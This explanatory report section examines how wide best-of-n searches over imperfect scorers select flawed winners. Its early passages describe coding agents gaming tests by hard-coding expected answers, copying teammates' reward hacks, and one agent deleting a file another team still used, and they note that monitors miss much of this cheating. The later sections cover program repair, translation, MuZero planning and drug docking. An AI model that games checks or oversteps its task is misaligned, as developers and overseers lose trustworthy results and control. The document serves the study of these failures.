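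Held-out tests also lose their value if the planner uses them to choose. If a developer generates 100 programs and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score will tend to be too high, for the reasons given by Smith and Winkler. The agent search had this problem because it used its private grade to decide which of 100 agents survived. Srikanth and colleagues therefore compared the agents again on four benchmarks that had not influenced the search. The final agent beat the original on all four, but an agent from halfway through the search did even better on two of them.

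Another option is to have a language model read the finished program, which Gabor and colleagues found more useful than held-out tests. On the problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program and caught every known case of cheating or shortcuts. But there were only 12 such cases, and the researchers checked only a sample of the programs that no method had flagged.

Judges did worse on more varied material. According to *SpecBench*, GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cheating in 517 agent runs that covered 54 kinds of cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to monitor its evaluations and treats the cheating rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases.

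*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks that software can detect when an agent uses them. The software can reliably count these uses without a judge. A real project also has loopholes that nobody planted, and a developer still needs held-out tests or a judge to find those.

### From one run to a hundred

Most published cheating rates describe single runs. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

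If a planner ran the same agent n times and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one cheat would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, the earlier formula for rare plans, where p is the rate of cheating per run.

| Model | Rate per run | At least one cheat in 10 runs | At least one cheat in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | over 99.9% |

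A model that almost never cheats in single runs would therefore produce at least one cheat in more than half of searches with 100 candidates. This calculation assumes p is the same for every task. If all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating happened in one of the 25 scenarios, the rate there would be 20%. A search with 100 runs would then almost certainly include a cheat in that scenario and would never include one in the other 24, so the average across scenarios would be 4% instead of 55%. Any variation in p between tasks lowers the average, so 55% is the maximum.

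Whether the planner chooses a cheat depends on how the cheat scores against honest runs. Suppose the scorer is a pass-or-fail test, every cheat passes, and 60% of all runs are honest and pass. A planner that picks one of the passing runs at random would choose a cheat 1.3% of the time, however many runs it compares. If no honest run can pass, it would choose a cheat in 55% of searches with 100 runs. The figure would also be 55% if the scorer rated cheats above all honest work, but a judge that detects cheats could bring it close to zero.

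Some tasks can't be passed by any honest run. *EvilGenie* includes nine problems whose tests are faulty or reject some valid answers. Codex hard-coded the expected answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 problems with clear requirements. A wide search would make this worse because honest attempts would keep failing until one attempt cheated.

The runs may also not be independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, put about 20,000 agents in groups that could see a shared record of each other's submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

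When candidates in a search share such a record, one early cheat can raise the rate of cheating for all later candidates. The limit on how often a rare plan can win then no longer applies, because it depends on a fixed p. Vaid's results also suggest that a planner that filters out cheats should remove them from both the record and the ranking.

Estimating p is difficult when cheating is rare. If a developer runs an agent 100 times and sees no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the theory of extreme values described earlier to develop a method for a similar problem. For each test question, they estimated the probability, however small, that a model would respond with some unwanted behavior. The highest probability in a set of questions grew predictably with the size of the set, so they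 could forecast results for sets up to about a thousand times larger.

Their forecasts are about the variety of questions users ask, whereas a planner draws many candidates for one task. A developer could still use the same approach to find the tasks where cheating is most likely, but a forecast of how often cheats appear would not show how the scorer ranks them.

### Proof checkers

Computers can check formal proofs almost perfectly. Brown and colleagues used Lean, a proof checker, on up to 10,000 candidate proofs for each of 130 problems. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as scorers without false positives. This makes f zero in the formula for test suites, so accuracy approaches 100% as n grows, provided the generator can find a proof at all. If the checker runs out of time on a valid proof, the planner only has to draw more candidates.

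A proof that passes after 10,000 failures is therefore as trustworthy as one that passes on the first attempt. With a test suite, a late success is more likely than an early one to be a false positive, because late successes usually come from hard problems.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what people meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero up. A theorem written without accounting for this can be true for a trivial reason, or false when the intended theorem is true. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, a valid proof can derive any conclusion from them. The checker correctly accepts such proofs, and a wide search is likely to find one because they are often short.

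The risk is greater when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. Suppose 90% of a model's formal statements are faithful to the original problem but hard, so that only 1% of its attempts to prove them succeed. The other 10% are accidentally easier than the original, and half of the attempts to prove them succeed. A planner that generates each statement with its proof and keeps the first pair that passes will return a proof of the wrong statement about 85% of the time. If a person settles on a correct statement beforehand, every proof that passes proves the intended theorem. The person has to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

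## Wide searches in robot planning, translation, drug screening and program repair

Weak scorers were already a problem for wide searches before coding agents existed. Researchers in program repair, machine translation, robot planning and drug screening have greatly widened their searches and examined the top-scoring candidates. These candidates have mostly improved in drug screening but sometimes got worse in the other fields.

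### More patches, fewer repairs

A *program repair* system tries many small changes to a faulty program, runs the project's tests on each one, and returns the first change, or *patch*, that passes. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) widened the search of two such systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real bugs from eight open-source projects. Both try the most promising patches first. SPR orders them by hand-written rules, and Prophet uses a model trained on programmers' patches.

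The standard search alters the 200 program statements most likely to contain the bug. Long and Rinard raised this to 2,000 and allowed more elaborate conditions and replacement values. Together these changes multiplied the number of patch templates per bug by 12 or 13. Each search could run for up to 12 hours. The table covers the bugs for which Prophet's search space contained a correct patch.

| Prophet's search | Bugs with a correct patch in the search space | Correct patch passed first | Wrong patch passed first | Ran out of time |
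|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 statements (standard) | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 statements, more elaborate changes | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, more elaborate changes | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The widest search space contained correct patches for five more bugs than the standard one, but Prophet repaired nine fewer. Some of this loss came from lack of time, but results for the interpreter of the programming language PHP, one of the eight projects, show that wrong patches also prevented repairs. When Prophet could write more elaborate conditions but still altered only 200 statements, it found a passing patch in time for all 13 PHP bugs that had a correct patch in the search space. But it repaired seven of them instead of ten, because a wrong patch passed first in three more cases.

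Outside PHP, patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one or more. For PHP the ratio was in the tens, probably because PHP had 8,471 tests, over ten times as many as any other project. A richer search space changes the chances c and f in the earlier formula for test suites, whereas drawing more programs does not. Here the richer space added far more wrong patches that passed the tests than correct ones. Most patches from older repair systems deleted part of the program, which can pass when few tests use that part.

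In the standard search, Prophet's learned ordering repaired 15 bugs and SPR's rules repaired 11. Prophet lost this advantage in the widest search, where it repaired six bugs and SPR repaired seven. A programmer who read Prophet's first ten passing patches would have found a correct one for 16 bugs in the standard search and eight in the widest.

Better tests can remove wrong patches much more thoroughly. Long and Rinard describe an earlier result for a system called GenProg, in which at most two extra tests per bug eliminated every patch except the five correct ones. GenProg's search space contained no correct patches for the remaining bugs, so extra tests couldn't help it fix them.

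### Translations that shrink to nothing

A neural translation model gives a probability for each possible next word, based on the source sentence and the words so far. A translation's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so the same model generates and scores translations. *Beam search* builds translations one word at a time and keeps only the k most probable partial ones at each step, where k, the *beam size*, is the search breadth. Researchers often judge the result with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the wording matches a human translation.

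In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) varied the beam size for eight language pairs. The best size ranged from 4 to about 30. Widening the beam beyond that lowered BLEU in almost all cases, mainly because the selected translations became shorter. Other researchers saw the same decline, and *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) called it the "beam search curse".

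Other faults also became more common in the selected translations as beams widened. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Auli and colleagues found that an English–French system copied the source sentence in 2.6% of outputs with a beam of 1 and 3.5% with a beam of 20. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that wider beams in a multilingual system produced more translations in the wrong language.

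Beam search can miss the highest-scoring translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds it. Each added word contributes the logarithm of a probability below one, which is negative, so the score falls as a translation gets longer. The search can therefore abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences, using an English-to-German model.

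| Search | Missed the highest-scoring translation | Returned an empty translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation contained no words. Even a beam search of width 100 missed the highest-scoring translation 53.6% of the time, so practical systems worked well partly because their searches often failed to find it.

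*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) explains how this can happen even with a perfectly trained model. Suppose a long sentence has 10,000 equally good translations, and one in 1,000 such examples in the training data has a blank where the translation should be. A model that learns these frequencies exactly gives the empty translation a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each good one about 1 in 10,000. A single random draw would almost always be good, but a system that drew 100 translations and kept the most probable would return the empty one about 10% of the time. With 10,000 draws, it would nearly always return the empty one.

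The effect of sentence length fits this explanation. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation fell as sentences got longer. But the number of good translations apparently grew much faster than that probability fell, which left each with a smaller share of the total probability, so the empty translation was the most probable more often. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, it was the most probable for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

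### Correcting for length

The usual fix is to divide a translation's score by its length, which removes most of the advantage of short translations. With this correction, Koehn and Knowles found that the best beam size rose to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, and the best BLEU improved for five of the eight language pairs. Beams wider than that still lowered quality.

Stahlberg and Byrne tested the correction on 48% of their sentences because the corrected exact search took too long on the rest. The correction prevented the collapse, raising the BLEU of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Examining every possible translation still brought no benefit, since an ordinary beam of 10 without the correction reached 37.0.

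Banning very short translations worked less well than fixing the exact length. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the top-scoring translations were only 30% to 50% as long as the source. These resemble the substitutes that Arbital predicts when programmers block one plan at a time. Yoshida and colleagues instead searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens, and the results were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a full sentence.

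### Newer translation systems

In larger models, too, the most probable output was sometimes empty. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on 1,000 instructions with three language models of 7 billion parameters each. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of instructions with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA with further training on conversations or instructions.

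There is less evidence about wide beams in newer translation systems. *Salute the Classic* (2024) suggests that the problem may not apply to large language models, but it compared a beam of five with random sampling, and many older systems got worse only with beams wider than five. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) tested NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model, from English into 124 languages. A beam of seven improved results for only about half of them.

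*Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top entries in recent WMT translation competitions generated many candidates and used a separate scorer to choose among them, instead of relying on the most probable translation. They did this either while translating or to prepare training data. One common scorer is a *quality estimator*, a model that predicts the quality of a translation without comparing it to a human translation.

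This kind of search can bring large improvements. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used best-of-n with up to 1,024 candidates and five sizes of language model. Bilingual raters judged English–Japanese translations of 50 passages at each size. Going from one candidate to 1,024 raised the smallest model's average rating from 45.7 to 62.2 and the largest model's from 69.4 to 74.6. Human translations averaged 73.5.

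For English–Icelandic, overlap with the human translations fell substantially as the search widened, for every model except the largest. The top-scoring translations increasingly mixed in other languages. For one passage, the top score rose from 0.30 with one candidate to 0.41 with 256 and 0.80 with 1,024. The winner among the 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese. It conveyed the English fairly well, whereas the attempts at Icelandic were mostly gibberish. The quality estimator appears to give high scores to the right meaning in the wrong language, and no candidate in Icelandic was good enough to score higher.

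Other learned scorers didn't reveal the problem, because their ratings of the winning Icelandic translations also kept rising, even when the scoring included a comparison with a human translation. Only scores from simple measures of shared words and characters fell.

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) directly tested whether learned scorers make the same errors. The researchers drew 128 translations of each passage from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, selected one with various scorers, and had people mark the errors in the winners for six language pairs. In this human evaluation, selecting with a single learned scorer did no better than taking the most probable word at each step, although other learned scorers generally rated the winners higher. Tan and colleagues compared their winners with a random draw, which may be easier to beat.

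Selecting the translation with the best average rank across several scorers produced significantly better translations. The combination that did best overall included both learned scorers and simple measures of shared wording. This diversity may explain why it worked, whereas the reward models that failed on Python programs mostly favored the same kind of wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues tested early stopping, which draws eight translations at a time and ends when the best score has nearly stopped rising. When a quality estimator scored the candidates, early stopping gave about one point more overlap with human translations than using all 512 candidates, for each of three translation models. A language-model judge also rated the early-stopped translations better for two of the three models, but learned scorers gave mixed results.

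When they instead rated each candidate by its average similarity to the others, stopping early gave nearly the same overlap as drawing all 512. A strange translation can't be selected this way unless many other candidates resemble it. The method would also reject an excellent translation that differs from the rest, the equivalent of Move 37 in Go.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

Robots and game-playing programs can plan by using a model learned from experience to predict the results of their actions. They score each sequence of actions by the reward the model predicts. These predictions are least reliable in situations unlike the training data, and a search for high predicted rewards can select actions that lead to those situations.

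*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) describes a planner controlling a chemical reactor with three valves. The researchers trained a model on data from an ordinary controller, then searched for the valve settings the model rated best. The resulting plan changed the settings abruptly, and the reactor behaved very differently than the model predicted.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured what happens as such a search widens. They studied MuZero, a DeepMind program with three learned parts: a policy that suggests actions, a model that predicts what follows, and a value function that estimates future reward. Before each action, MuZero runs *simulations* of possible futures, mostly following the policy's suggestions. The usual number of simulations was between 10 and 50 in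 the seven tasks they used for this test, which included simulated robots, arcade games and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

Hamrick and colleagues found that searching with the usual number of simulations raised the median reward by 7.4 percentage points over acting without search. With 625 simulations, the median was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Reward rose slightly on two tasks, fell on one, and showed no overall change on the rest. They suggest that errors in the model may have accumulated.

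They then replaced the learned model with the real simulator. More searching now helped in every task but one, although the typical improvement was only about 2 points. When they tested MuZero on unfamiliar mazes, performance with the learned model dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations, while performance with the real simulator began to fall only at 3,125. Perfect predictions of what follows each action delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, because the value function still made mistakes.

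The value function's mistakes hurt performance most when the search ignored the policy. In Sokoban, a search that examined all five possible actions at each step and took the one with the highest estimated value did much worse than following the policy without search, even with the real simulator. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value estimates are least accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes. This matches Yudkowsky's ten-action example, in which the noisiest estimates rank highest, and shows that a search can go wrong with only five options.

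*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports a similar dependence on the policy. In the arcade game Breakout, more simulations with the learned model improved play, but the search never did better than the policy alone.

Proposed fixes keep the planner close to familiar behavior. The method in the reactor paper discourages action sequences unlike those in the training data. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner and colleagues (2022) warn that planners exploit learned models, and they make planning nearly the same as sampling. Their planner learns a distribution over whole sequences of actions and results, then multiplies each sequence's probability by a factor that favors the desired outcome. The result has the same form as the tilted distribution behind soft best-of-n, so a sequence to which the model assigns an extremely low probability needs an enormous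 factor to be chosen.

### Drug screening with billions of molecules

Chemists looking for new drugs use *docking* programs, which fit a three-dimensional model of a molecule into a pocket on a protein and estimate how well it binds. This estimate is the score, and the number of molecules in the library is the search breadth. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (2026), libraries now list close to 100 billion molecules for sale. Researchers usually look only at the top-scoring 0.01% of molecules or fewer.

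Laboratory tests then measure the true value of a few high scorers. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* describes a search of 138 million molecules for ones that bind to the dopamine D4 receptor. Of the molecules tested, 24% were active. The search found 81 new chemical types, and 30 of these were active at concentrations below one micromolar. The strongest was active at less than one five-thousandth of that concentration. In a similar search of over 150 million molecules for the melatonin receptor MT1, 39% of those tested were active.

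In the D4 study, the chemists tested molecules across a range of scores instead of only the best, so they could measure something close to Q(u), the average true value at each rank. The hit rate declined almost steadily as the scores got worse, with no clear drop at the top. From these results, they estimated that one molecule in 873 would bind at one micromolar or better, or about 158,000 in the whole library.

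The ChemSTEP paper reports that direct comparisons suggest larger libraries yield higher hit rates and more potent molecules than smaller ones. But *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* (2024), another review, warns that a larger library is more likely to contain *artifacts*, molecules that score well only because of weaknesses in the docking program. The best scores improve with the logarithm of library size, so each tenfold increase in size improves them by about the same amount.

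Even a small share of artifacts could cause serious problems in a very large library. Suppose one molecule in a million is an artifact that outscores every genuine binder, and a laboratory can test the top 500 molecules. With a library of 100 million, artifacts would take 100 of the 500 places. With 500 million, they would take all of them, and the hit rate would fall to zero even though the library contained five times as many good molecules. The results with 138 million molecules rule out a problem this severe for the D4 receptor at that size, but not for libraries hundreds of times larger.

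Testing molecules at several score levels would reveal such a failure, and the chemists could then choose molecules that score below the artifacts. In the D4 study, having people inspect the high-scoring molecules was a weaker safeguard. The molecules they picked were more potent, but the hit rate was no higher.

### Where true value fell and what helped

| Search | Widest search | What became more common among the winners | Effect on true value |
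|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair, scored by tests | 2,000 statements and more elaborate changes | Wrong patches that pass | Fell |
| Translation, scored by the model's own probability | Every possible translation | Short, copied and empty translations | Fell |
| Translation, scored by a quality estimator | 1,024 candidates | Text in the wrong language, for Icelandic | Rose for Japanese, fell for Icelandic |
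| Planning, scored by learned predictions | 625 simulations | Not measured | Fell slightly overall |
| Drug screening, scored by docking | Billions of molecules | Artifacts | Rose in the available comparisons |

Only in drug screening does the mix of top-ranked candidates appear to change without a measured loss. Artifacts may be taking more of the top places, but the good molecules are improving too. In program repair and probability-based translation, researchers identified the kinds of candidate that became more common at the top and showed that results got worse. In the MuZero experiments, reward fell in some tasks, but Hamrick and colleagues didn't sort the chosen plans by kind. Their evidence that learned estimates caused the decline comes from replacing the model and the search method.

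The most successful fixes used information the original scorer lacked. Length correction worked because researchers knew that a translation should be about as long as its source. Extra tests removed wrong patches, and laboratory tests remove molecules that don't bind. A second scorer helped only when its errors were different from the first scorer's, as the Icelandic translations showed.

Most of the candidates that exploited the scorer in these fields resemble the warehouse plan that drops twenty trips, because the scorer overrated them. Only translation had a separate rule that lowered the score, which was a minimum length. Program repair comes closest to the single waybill, since a patch that deletes a feature passes the tests but defeats their purpose. Even there, the tests were the only scorer, so breaking a rule didn't add to the score. These cases therefore can't show how often a planner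 would find a way to score higher by getting around a safeguard.

People can also test the winners of these searches with little effort or loss. One laboratory test can show that a molecule fails to bind, and anyone can see that a translation is empty. The warehouse, by contrast, would ship nearly 2,000 uninspected orders if it tried the single waybill for a week to find out its true value.
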